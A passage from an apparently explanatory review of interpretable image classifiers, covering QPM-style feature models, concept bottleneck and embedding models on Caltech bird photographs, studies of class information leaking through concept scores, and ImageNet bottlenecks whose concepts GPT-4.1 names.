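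The error explains most of the change in correctness, and the rectangles much less. The original complaint was therefore right, but it wasn't about the main cause of the bad score. With both corrections, ProtoPNet has higher correctness than any of the other 23 combinations in the original study, though its contrastivity is still low.

The high score comes from one model based on ResNet-50. Opłatek and colleagues trained their own models and wrote their own version of the test. With similarity maps, correctness was 0.73 for ResNet-50, 0.48 for VGG-19 and 0.49 for DenseNet-169. The last two scores are about what a random order would get. ProtoPNet's maps can be a good guide to which parts matter, but apparently not with every base network.

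Correctness also covers only half of the explanation "this looks like that". It tests whether the highlighted region of the new picture matters to the prediction, but not whether that region has anything recognisable in common with the training patch shown next to it. In about half of the matches, the two patches didn't even share a part.

### Five shared features for each class

*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes every class by five features from a shared list of 50, instead of comparing patches with prototypes. A feature here is one map produced by the network, averaged over the picture. Each feature has to be used for many classes, which discourages it from simply detecting one of them. A feature that only detected cardinals would do little to explain why a bird was classified as a cardinal. PIP-Net has this problem, since some of its prototypes have 99% of their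 activity on a single class.

They build the model in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, with an added reward for features that are active in different places.
2. Choose 50 of the features and assign five to each class. An optimisation program looks for features that correlate strongly with their classes, differ from one another and are active in small regions. No two classes may have the same five.
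3. Train the network further with these assignments fixed, so that each feature adapts to the classes that share it.

A class's score is the sum of its five features, each with a weight of 1. Fifty features allow about 2.1 million different sets of five, far more than 200 species need.

This makes it easy to compare two similar species. QPM gives the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird four features in common, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

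$$S_{\text{bronzed}} - S_{\text{shiny}} = f_a - f_b .$$

Here $f_a$ is the feature that only the bronzed cowbird has, and $f_b$ is the one that only the shiny cowbird has. For every photograph, the choice between these two species depends only on which feature is stronger. In the examples, $f_a$ is active at the bird's red eye, which people also use to tell the species apart. When the red eye isn't visible, the model can mistake a bronzed cowbird for a shiny one, as the explanation predicts.

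*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) extended the method so that more species have such a close partner. It finds the pairs of classes that the original black box treats as most alike, choosing half as many pairs as there are classes, and aims for at least that many pairs that share all but one feature. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026; not the Zimmermann who tested single units) applied the approach to DINOv2. It leaves DINOv2 unchanged and trains a small network to turn DINOv2's activations for each patch into new features.

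| Model | Accuracy on Caltech birds | Black box for comparison | Features in total | Features per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 79.4% | 86.6% | 202 | 202 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.6% | 731 | 12 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 86.6% | 50 | 5 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 86.6% | 50 | 5 |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3% | 87.9% | 50 | 5 |
| DINO-QPM, compact | 88.3% | 87.9% | 40 | 4 |

The first four models used a ResNet-50 and photographs cropped to the bird. DINO-QPM used whole photographs, on which the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 83.9% and QPM 82.9%. The black box it is compared with is a linear classifier on DINOv2's summary of the whole picture. DINO-QPM is slightly more accurate, but it has several trained layers that the linear classifier lacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that DINOv2's designers reported higher accuracy for a linear classifier with more inputs. It is safer to say that using five features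 per species loses little or no accuracy here than that it improves accuracy.

The approach also works on ImageNet, where QPM reached 74.2% and CHiQPM 75.3%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. These results are strong evidence against a large trade-off between accuracy and a readable final step, and they support Rudin's view in this respect, even for photographs. But a deep network still computes the 50 features, and the sum is only as understandable as those features.

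CHiQPM can also return several species when its top prediction is uncertain. It ranks the features of that prediction by strength and lists the species that share the strongest ones, so a blackish bird with no visible eye might produce a list of black birds. Its lists average 2.9 species when they must include the right one for about 92.5% of the birds, compared with 1.7 for a standard method that ignores the features. At 95%, the averages are 9.1 and 2.4. Requiring the list to make sense to a reader therefore makes it much longer when it must almost always include the right species.

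### Do the features match real bird attributes?

Norrenbrock and colleagues used the Caltech workers' labels to check whether species that look alike to people are also similar in QPM. They calculated the similarity between species from how often the workers saw each of the 312 attributes in each species. For the 25 most similar pairs, they divided the sum of the model's own similarities by the sum of the similarities from the labels. They called this ratio Structural Grounding.

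In QPM, two species that share $k$ of their five features have a similarity of $k/5$. The two cowbirds share four features, and their labels have a similarity of 0.97, so this pair alone would score 0.8/0.97, or 82%. No two species can share all five features, so the highest possible total is about 82% if the other pairs are as alike as the cowbirds. QPM scored 47.9%, or about 2.3 shared features per pair, and CHiQPM scored 75.0%, or about 3.6. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 34.0%, ProtoPool 13.9% and PIP-Net 6.7%.

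CHiQPM scores higher partly because its designers required similar classes to share features. They used the black-box network, not the workers' labels, to decide which classes were similar, so the high score still shows that the network and the workers largely agree about which species are alike.

Structural Grounding depends only on which species share features, so it doesn't test what any feature responds to. A feature for the water behind two similar gulls would count as much as a feature for their beaks. Swapping the names of the "red eye" and "black wing" features throughout the model wouldn't change the score either.

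Another measure, Feature Alignment, does assess single features. It takes the attribute whose presence raises a feature's activation most and divides the increase by the feature's average activation. If a feature's activation averages 0.5 over all photographs, 2.1 when a bird has a red eye and 0.2 when it doesn't, its alignment is (2.1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 3.8. The average alignment of CHiQPM's features is also 3.8, compared with 3.0 without a training penalty that Norrenbrock and colleagues designed to make features match general concepts.

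That increase is hard to interpret, because a feature that is active less often has a lower average activation, which raises the ratio. A feature that responds perfectly to an attribute scores 2 if half of the birds have the attribute and 10 if a tenth do. The four versions of CHiQPM in the comparison follow this pattern exactly:

| Training penalty | Share of features active | Feature Alignment |
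|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 3.0 |
| Penalty on all features | 31.3% | 3.4 |
| Penalty on features of other species | 26.4% | 3.6 |
| CHiQPM's penalty | 22.3% | 3.8 |

The features may have become more meaningful, but the measure would probably have risen anyway as they became sparser.

The name "red eye" can mislead because, as Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge, QPM's features generally respond to several unrelated things. Among photographs of the two cowbirds, the feature's activation was higher when workers had marked a red eye, by almost four times its average activation. Across all 200 species, most of this difference disappeared because the feature also responded to different properties in other birds. The researchers suggest that a feature may have one meaning among similar species and several overall, but they present this single feature only as anecdotal evidence.

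Even the cowbird result is ambiguous. Training adjusted this feature to help separate bronzed from shiny cowbirds, and a red eye is a good sign that a cowbird is bronzed. A feature that responded to any other difference between the species, such as a slight difference in head shape, could therefore produce a similar result. Covering the eye in photographs of bronzed cowbirds would be a better test, ideally along with covering other parts of the head.

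### Features in the right place

Zimmermann and colleagues evaluated DINO-QPM with a Plausibility score, the share of the features' total activation that falls inside the bird's outline or a small margin around it. DINO-QPM scored 95.0%, compared with 82.9% for QPM with a ResNet-50 and 42.6% for the linear classifier on DINOv2. The score is higher when a model responds to the bird instead of the background, but it doesn't distinguish a beak from a wing or use the 312 attributes.

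A high Plausibility score also doesn't prove that the evidence came from the bird. The researchers built a version of DINO-QPM that classified birds from DINOv2's summary of the whole picture and calculated its maps separately, from the patches. It scored 99.2%, although its predictions didn't use the maps directly. They accept that the score means less for this version than for the main one, where each feature is the average of its map.

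In the main version of DINO-QPM, the patches have the same weakness as ProtoPNet's. DINOv2 is a transformer, and its layers exchange information between all parts of the picture, so the activations for one patch can contain information about every other patch. DINO-QPM's accuracy may even depend on this. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.5% with the largest version of DINOv2 tested, whose patch activations had little in common with the summary of the whole picture. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that these patches contained too little information about the rest of the picture. In one comparison, DINO-QPM separates Brewer's blackbird from the rusty blackbird by a feature that is active at the beak, which bird guides also recommend checking. The map shows where the feature is active, but the information behind it could have come from another part of the bird, such as the wing.

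## Concept bottleneck models on bird photographs

People gave QPM's "red eye" feature its name after the network had learned it. With a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose the names first and train the network to output a score for each one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the best-known version on the Caltech birds. A deep network $g$ turns a photograph $x$ into 112 scores for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and a single layer of weights $f$ turns those scores into a species:

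$$\hat y = f(g(x)).$$

Because $f$ never receives the photograph, a person can read the scores, change one that looks wrong and see which species the model then predicts.

### Three ways to train the model

The workers who described the birds often disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues settled these disagreements by majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species have the same labels. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the photographs of a crow species, every photograph of that species got the label "black wings", even those in which the wings are out of sight. The researchers kept the 112 attributes that the vote assigned to at least ten species.

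They compared three kinds of training:

- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict the attribute labels from photographs, and $f$ learns to predict the species from the true labels. Only at test time does $f$ receive the scores that $g$ produces.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its scores.
- **Joint:** both learn together, minimising the species loss plus $\lambda$ times the attribute losses. For the birds, $\lambda$ was 0.01, so an error on one attribute cost a hundredth as much as an equal error on the species.

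| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 90.7% (using probes) |

The joint model is only 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard network. The attribute accuracies are misleadingly high, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a model that always predicted "absent" would usually be right. The F1 score, which penalises both missed attributes and false alarms, averaged 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the probes.

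Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared on one type of background, and for the test they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network identified 37.3% of these birds and the joint model 51.8%. Species with the same wing colour had appeared on many different backgrounds, so the background predicted wing colour poorly. Training on attributes can therefore change what a model relies on, although the joint model still misidentified nearly half of these birds.

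### Correcting the scores

To measure the benefit of corrections, Koh and colleagues simulated a person who always knows the attributes' true values. They randomly picked groups of related attributes, such as all the wing colours, and replaced the model's scores with the true values if that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy rose substantially for the independent and sequential models, but only after several groups were corrected. With knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis on a four-level scale, supplying two true values reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

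The joint bird model, the most accurate of the three, did not improve with corrections. Its scores have no fixed limits, so Koh and colleagues had to choose a number to stand for "yes", which they suspect was part of the problem. When they retrained it with scores between 0 and 1, corrections worked better but accuracy without corrections fell to 77.6%.

The simulated person also had an unrealistic advantage. The "true" values came from the majority vote, and each species has its own combination of them, so supplying all 112 in effect identified the species. Someone looking at a single photograph might report a female's dull breast where the table lists the male's bright one. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are optimistic, both for this reason and because real people make mistakes.

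### Concept embedding models

A score for "white wings" is a single number, which leaves little room for anything else that might help to identify the bird. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept a list of numbers instead. For concept $i$, the network calculates two vectors from the photograph, $c_i^+$ for "present" and $c_i^-$ for "absent", and a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. It then passes on the mixture

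$$c_i = p_i\, c_i^+ + (1 - p_i)\, c_i^- .$$

Each vector has 16 numbers, so the final layer receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. A person corrects the model by setting $p_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the program makes such corrections at random a quarter of the time so that the final layer learns to respond to them.

This design identified 77.1% of the Caltech birds, compared with 73.4% for a similar network trained without concepts and 73.0% for an ordinary bottleneck model with scores between 0 and 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that a model no longer has to compromise between accuracy and interpretability.

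However, the person sees only $p_i$. Suppose that the "present" vector for white wings is (3, 0) for a gull and (0, 3) for a tern. The person sees a score of 1 for both birds, but the final layer can use the vectors to tell them apart. The researchers similarly found that, in the trained model, white-winged birds of the same type had similar "white wings" vectors. They regard this as a sign that the vectors have captured a meaningful hierarchy, but it also means that the "white wings" vector contains information about the species.

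The named concepts may also contribute less to the accuracy than the design suggests. A model trained with only 28 randomly chosen attributes still reached 76.8% accuracy.

### Class information hidden in a concept score

Researchers call this problem leakage: a concept's score or vector carries information about the class beyond what the concept means. It can happen with single numbers too. Suppose species A and species B both have wing bars, and a bottleneck model gives "wing bars" a score of 0.90 for photographs of A and 0.97 for photographs of B. A person would read both as "yes". But the final layer could calculate

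$$S_B - S_A = 100 \times (s - 0.935),$$

which is −3.5 for A and +3.5 for B, and so identify both species correctly. If a person looks at a photograph of species A, sees the wing bars clearly and raises the score to 1, the difference becomes +6.5 and the model switches to the wrong species. The correction was accurate, but the final layer had learned to read the score as a code for the species.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues reported the problem within a year of Koh's paper, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They examined heatmaps for the bird concepts and found that some concept scores, such as those for wing pattern and leg colour, depended on the whole bird. They also found that joint training puts information about the class into the scores, and suggested training the concept stage without reference to the class.

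Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that separate training isn't enough to keep other information out of the concept scores. They trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using a collection that contained no 4s or 5s. The true answer was always "no" for both concepts, so it couldn't help predict whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted this from the scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A score depends on how far a digit is from looking like a 4 or a 5, and that distance differs between, for example, a 1 and an 8.

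Leakage got worse when the list of concepts was incomplete. In another experiment, the class depended on three independent yes-or-no properties, but the model had labels for only two. A network given the true values of those two could separate the classes with a score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, because its two concept scores also carried information about the third property. Adding an unlabelled unit to hold the missing property didn't reliably prevent the leakage.

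One remedy is to round each score to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial data where the concepts reveal nothing about the class. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can carry a surprising amount of information. For example, eight yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code.

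Rounding also lowers accuracy. In 2022, Marton Havasi and others proposed keeping the yes-or-no concepts and sending other information through a separate side channel. Their model also predicts the concepts one after another so that it can learn how they are correlated (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). Sun, Yuan and colleagues object in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) that the side channel makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

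Heatmaps in later work also looked wrong. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that bird models did not need a part to be visible to score it, and that concepts with similar scores often had similar heatmaps. This evidence is suggestive at best, because heatmaps can themselves be misleading.

### An audit of the bird labels

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published a more thorough audit of where these models' accuracy comes from. They first compared the majority-vote labels with the workers' labels for individual photographs and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. When they kept only the labels that workers were most certain about, agreement rose to just 84%.

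The mismatch has several causes. A bird's legs may be hidden, and if males and females differ, the vote records only the more common plumage. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing the tail when the photograph showed only the head. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, a worker saw an attribute that the vote had marked as absent.

Concept models match the majority-vote labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model which followed the evidence in each photograph would match only about 82%, so the models must be recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes. A model that read photographs better than the workers did could legitimately exceed 82%, though no model can see the colour of legs that are hidden. The same concept models matched the workers' labels for individual photographs only about 81% of the time.

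The labels are also a poor basis for identifying birds. The best classifier trained on the workers' labels reached 37.5% accuracy. The researchers couldn't use the majority-vote labels for this test because a lookup table would match them to the right species every time. They treated 37.5% as a rough reference point, not a limit, because the workers' labels are so noisy.

### Do the displayed scores explain the predictions?

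Saralajew and colleagues tested whether information bypasses the concept scores by training linear probes to predict the species from the scores alone. If a model is much more accurate than the probe, the model's predictions probably depend on information the scores don't show. They repeated the test with the scores rounded to yes or no, and with models trained on the labels for individual photographs.

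| Training labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Majority vote | bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Individual photographs | embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Individual photographs | bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The gap is largest for the embedding model trained on individual photographs, at about 15 percentage points. A probe on its hidden vectors reached 68.6%, so the vectors contained the missing information and the probe could extract it. The bottleneck model's smaller gaps are harder to interpret because they may be partly due to its final layer being trained together with the rest of the network, while the probe was not.

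With majority-vote labels, rounding the scores hardly reduced the probe's accuracy, as one would expect if the pattern of yes-or-no answers works as a code for the species. Rounding can remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.97, but it doesn't change a "yes" that came from recognising the species.

### Limiting each score to a small patch

Concept scores can carry class information even when the classifier receives no other input. To find where this information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models in which each concept has its own feature vectors and training uses only the majority-vote concept labels. They replaced the usual ResNet-50 with BagNet, which computes each score from one small patch, and again used a probe to predict the species from the scores.

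| Base network | Width of patch | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carry about as much information about the species as the workers' labels do. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in ResNet-50's scores comes from outside a local patch. Adding joint training to BagNet-33 raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, so the network improved its species predictions by making the scores worse measures of the concepts.

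They also found that a score can rise for a reason unrelated to the concept. In a standard bottleneck model, each score is the product of the lengths of two vectors and a measure of how closely their directions match. The lengths explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. Fixing both lengths reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. This suggests that the lengths carried information about the species, though the restriction may also have made the model harder to train.

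The fall from 72% to 43% is only a rough measure of leakage, because BagNet is a weaker network than ResNet-50 and some attributes, such as a pattern across the whole wing, don't fit in a small patch. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from legitimate evidence that wasn't available to BagNet. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the patch size, and that they didn't test every combination of design choices. They regard the series as evidence about how class information gets in, and don't claim to have divided the accuracy precisely between causes.

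### Wing scores that depend on the head

Because each patch is small, researchers can check where the evidence for a score came from. For each concept that BagNet-33 correctly detected, Saralajew and colleagues found the patch with the highest score and measured its distance from the body part that the workers had marked. They counted the location as correct if the patch was within about 34 pixels of that part in a photograph 224 pixels wide.

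| Body part | Correct location, majority-vote labels | Correct location, individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on majority-vote labels relied on the head to score bodies, wings and tails. Training on these labels encourages this shortcut. If every photograph of a species is labelled "striped wing", a network can predict the label from whatever identifies the species most easily, which for many birds is the head. The earlier hypothetical model, whose "wing bar" direction encoded the head pattern, is therefore fairly realistic.

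Training on labels for individual photographs reduced the problem but didn't solve it. In a stricter test, the researchers compared concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a yellow wing and a yellow breast. The best patch was closer to the right part than to the other one in 51.9% of cases with majority-vote labels and 56.9% with individual labels, where chance is 50%.

These results cover only the patch-based model. Standard bottleneck and embedding models mix information from the whole photograph, so the location of their strongest activation wouldn't show where the evidence came from.

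### Blurring the part

Occlusion works with any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random regions and unrelated body parts.

In the patch-based model, whose concept scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered its score by an average of 0.437, compared with about 0.28 for blurring an unrelated part and about 0.08 for a random blur. The scores depend on what is in the photograph, but often on the wrong part of it. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for the concepts describing them by only 0.135.

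In the embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by only 0.034, compared with about 0.031 for an unrelated part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A person comparing the scores before and after would see little reason for the change.

The small drop could partly reflect how the model turns an internal number into a probability. When the probability is near 1, a large fall in that number changes it little. If the number falls from 5 to 3, for example, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.953. Any damage to a photograph may change some predictions, so the 19.4% should also be compared with the result for random blurs, which the audit doesn't report. The finding that blurring the right part matters no more than blurring an unrelated one is stronger, because the problem of scale applies to both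 blurs. It also agrees with earlier work that the audit cites, in which Naveen Raman and others masked parts of the bird photographs. Masking changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether or not the masked part was relevant.

### The case for some leakage

In June 2026, four months before the audit, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argued in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers were wrong to try to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If two species differ only in leg colour and leg colour isn't on the list, a model that uses only the listed concepts can't tell them apart.

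He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $Y$ be the species, $X$ the photograph, $C$ the true concepts and $R$ the additional information that the model passes on. The expression $I(A;B \mid C)$ measures how much $B$ reveals about $A$ to someone who already knows $C$. The first condition, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C),$$

which means that $R$ contains everything in the photograph that helps to identify the species and isn't in the concepts, such as the leg colour. The second, localisation, requires the information about each concept to be in the part of the model that a person changes when correcting it. Changing the wing colour should then affect the prediction as much as the true wing colour would, and leave the information about the legs alone.

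To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga replaces all the concept scores with their true values during training, leaves the additional information in place, and penalises the model if it still gets the species wrong. He tested this on the Caltech birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model had 500 unlabelled units besides its 22 concept scores, and the other was an independently trained bottleneck model, which allows little leakage.

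| | With 500 extra units | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The model with extra units also benefited more from simulated corrections. Without the penalty, models of this kind hardly responded to corrections. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two independent models with different random starting points (4.5). Without the penalty, only 2.0 were.

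This is good evidence that a model can still be corrected despite leakage. The comparison of weights is less convincing evidence that the two models reach their predictions in the same way. The extra units account for most of the 26-point difference in accuracy, and many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If all the units were equally active, five weights of 2 would contribute 10 points to a species score, and 500 weights of 0.1 would contribute 50.

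Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems only half right, because the independent model's predictions follow entirely from its 22 scores, so a reader can trace its many mistakes to them. With the other model, a reader can't tell whether a prediction came from the concepts or from the 500 unlabelled numbers. The more accurate model is probably still the better choice for someone who mainly wants the right species.

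Espinosa Zarlenga considers the usual 112 attributes complete because each species has its own combination of majority-vote labels. Saralajew and colleagues also disagree with this, because the attributes workers saw in a photograph identify the bird only 37.5% of the time. Both are right about the labels they use, but only the workers' labels describe what a person could check in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless, but ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

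### How to tell harmless leakage from harmful

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which real people correct scores after looking at individual photographs. Neither the audit nor the defence includes one. The best photographs would be ones that contradict the majority-vote labels, such as a female without the male's bright breast. If an accurate correction makes the prediction worse, the final layer is using the score as a code for the species, as in the wing-bar example. Espinosa Zarlenga's simulations use the majority-vote values for corrections. Every such correction also provides information about the species, so a model could improve without using the attribute as people understand it.

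*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (November 2026) describes two automatic tests and applies them to small photographs of everyday objects instead of birds. The first replaces all of a trained model's concept scores with the true values. If the final layer uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should stay the same or rise. It rose for three of the four models and fell sharply for the fourth. The second test trains a model on shuffled concept labels. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, but the fourth model was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones. On the Caltech birds, the first test would be informative only with concept labels for individual photographs.

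A model could pass these tests even if its wing score depended on the bird's head, because a score based on the head can match the wing labels just as well. The concept scores in Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison would be equally high whether the model used the wing or the head. Showing that the score depends on the wing requires occlusion (covering parts of the image) or photographs of birds with an unusual combination of features.

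The additional information also needs testing. It might encode the colour of the legs, which would be harmless, or the sea behind an albatross, which would stop helping when the bird was photographed elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga sets such shortcuts aside as a problem of deep networks in general, but a model with 500 unlabelled units has more room for them than one with 22 concept scores. Koh's pasted backgrounds offer a way to check. If the extra accuracy disappears when the birds are pasted onto different backgrounds, the units were probably encoding the background.

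## Concept bottlenecks on ImageNet without human labels

The bottleneck models for birds relied on workers who had described every photograph, but nobody has labelled ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs with attributes. Since 2022, researchers have built bottlenecks that take their concepts from other datasets, from language models or from an existing network's own features. One of the newest comes within four percentage points of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet while using about five concepts per decision. But bottlenecks made of random words can also be accurate, so accuracy is weak evidence that the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after.

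### Three sources of concepts

Most of these models leave a trained network unchanged and add two small layers. The first turns the network's activations into concept scores, and the second turns the scores into a class. The models differ mainly in how the first layer learns its concepts.

Mert Yuksekgonul and others introduced the post hoc concept bottleneck model in 2022. It learns concepts from a separate collection of pictures. It finds a direction for "striped" as TCAV does, and a photograph's position along that direction is its score for stripes. If the network is CLIP, which matches images with captions, the direction can come from the word alone.

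The label-free model, from 2023, gets its list of concepts from a language model. CLIP rates how well each concept fits each training photograph, and the first layer learns to reproduce those ratings. VLG-CBM, from 2024, instead uses Grounding DINO, a program that searches a photograph for each concept and labels it "present" if it finds a confident match. Some of the suggested concepts can't be seen in a photograph, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions.

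DN-CBM, also from 2024, gets its concepts from the network by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations. It names each feature after the word whose CLIP embedding is closest to it. The method works only with CLIP. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a version for other image classifiers, the Mechanistic CBM.

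### From a black box to named concepts

They build the model in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a black-box classifier, which for ImageNet is a ResNet-50. Discard the features that are hardly ever active, as long as this barely affects the black box's predictions.
2. Show GPT-4.1 ten photographs that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group look similar to the first. GPT-4.1 describes the feature in a short phrase, without using class names, and the researchers merge phrases that mean nearly the same thing.
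3. Ask GPT-4.1 whether the concept is present in each of about 1,000 photographs, half of which activate the feature. It judges 25 photographs at a time and sees the feature's 25 strongest examples for reference.
4. Train the first new layer to predict these labels from the black box's activations, then train the second to predict the class from the concept scores. A penalty pushes most of the second layer's weights to zero.

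The autoencoder already provides a value for every feature, but a feature's name is only a guess about what activates it, so that value may not measure what the name describes. The third step trains on the labels so that the scores reflect the name instead of the feature.

The scores therefore depend on the accuracy of GPT-4.1's labels. In a test on the Caltech bird attributes, its labels matched the workers' 69.5% of the time when it was given 25 photographs at once and 74.0% when it was given them one at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from the workers' mistakes. Labelling ImageNet one photograph at a time would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370.

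### Counting the concepts behind a decision

The process produced 2,648 concepts for ImageNet and 278 for the birds, far too many for anyone to read through for each prediction. De Santis and colleagues therefore control how many concepts account for most of a class score. If concept $k$ has score $s_k$ and weight $w_k$, the size of its contribution is $u_k = |s_k w_k|$. With the contributions sorted from largest to smallest, the count is the smallest $n$ for which

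$$u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n \;\ge\; 0.95 \sum_k u_k .$$

Suppose the contributions are 5, 3, 1.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 10. The largest three add up to 9.2 and the largest four to 9.7, so the count is four. The researchers average the count over all photographs and classes, and adjust the penalty until the average reaches a target such as five.

An earlier measure counted the nonzero weights for each class, which limits a class to a few concepts in total. This is awkward for a class such as "pineapple" that includes both peeled fruit and plants in a field. The new measure allows many concepts per class, provided each photograph needs only a few of them.

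The remaining 5% can still matter, because the count is based on the size of each contribution, regardless of its sign. If the absolute values of all contributions total 10 and the two largest contributions are +5 and −4.7, those two make up 97% of the total but add up to only 0.3, which the other concepts could cancel.

For one ImageNet photograph of a bridegroom, the concept "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" contributed the most (4.07), followed by a group of people in formal clothes (2.06) and a man's suit with a tie (1.62). The concepts outside the top five added only 0.26 in total.

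### How much accuracy the models lose

De Santis and colleagues compared their model with three earlier ones at the same concept counts. The "5 to 30" columns give the average accuracy across targets of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 concepts.

| Model | Birds, 5 concepts | Birds, 5 to 30 | ImageNet, 5 concepts | ImageNet, 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 58.1% | 71.1% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| DN-CBM (transformer) | 48.1% | 66.2% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
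| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 72.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.70% | 74.2% | 72.18% | 73.6% |
| Black box | 76.67% | 76.67% | 76.15% | 76.15% |

With about five concepts per decision, the Mechanistic CBM scores 3.0 percentage points below the black box on birds and 4.0 below on ImageNet, while the label-free model scores 18.6 and 14.0 below. The Mechanistic CBM falls further behind on skin lesions, where it reaches 72.8% and the black box reaches 79.4%.

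The comparison with DN-CBM is less direct because DN-CBM uses CLIP instead of the black-box model in the table. VLG-CBM has no ImageNet result because labelling every image for every concept would have taken about 300 days on one GPU.

QPM, which uses five unnamed features per class, was about two percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the Mechanistic CBM. This difference is at most a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses by using named concepts, because QPM also retrains the underlying network.

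The results depend heavily on which model does the labelling. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, accuracy at five concepts fell to 56.8% on ImageNet but only to 71.4% on birds. The open-source model gave vaguer names, and merging similar ones left 1,768 concepts for ImageNet. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell less on birds because class information leaking through the scores can more easily make up for poor concepts there.

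They also checked how well the Mechanistic CBM predicts its own concepts. On ImageNet, it ranked a photograph labelled as having a concept above one labelled as lacking it 88.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But these labels also came from GPT-4.1, so the test measures how well the network learned GPT-4.1's judgements and can't show whether those judgements are right.

### Accurate models with meaningless concepts

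In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks from random strings of letters and from terms in Roman law. Both kinds were more than 85% accurate on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

The explanation is partly simple algebra. If $a$ is the list of activations and both added layers are linear, then the concept scores are $W_c a$ and the class scores are

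$$W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c)\, a .$$

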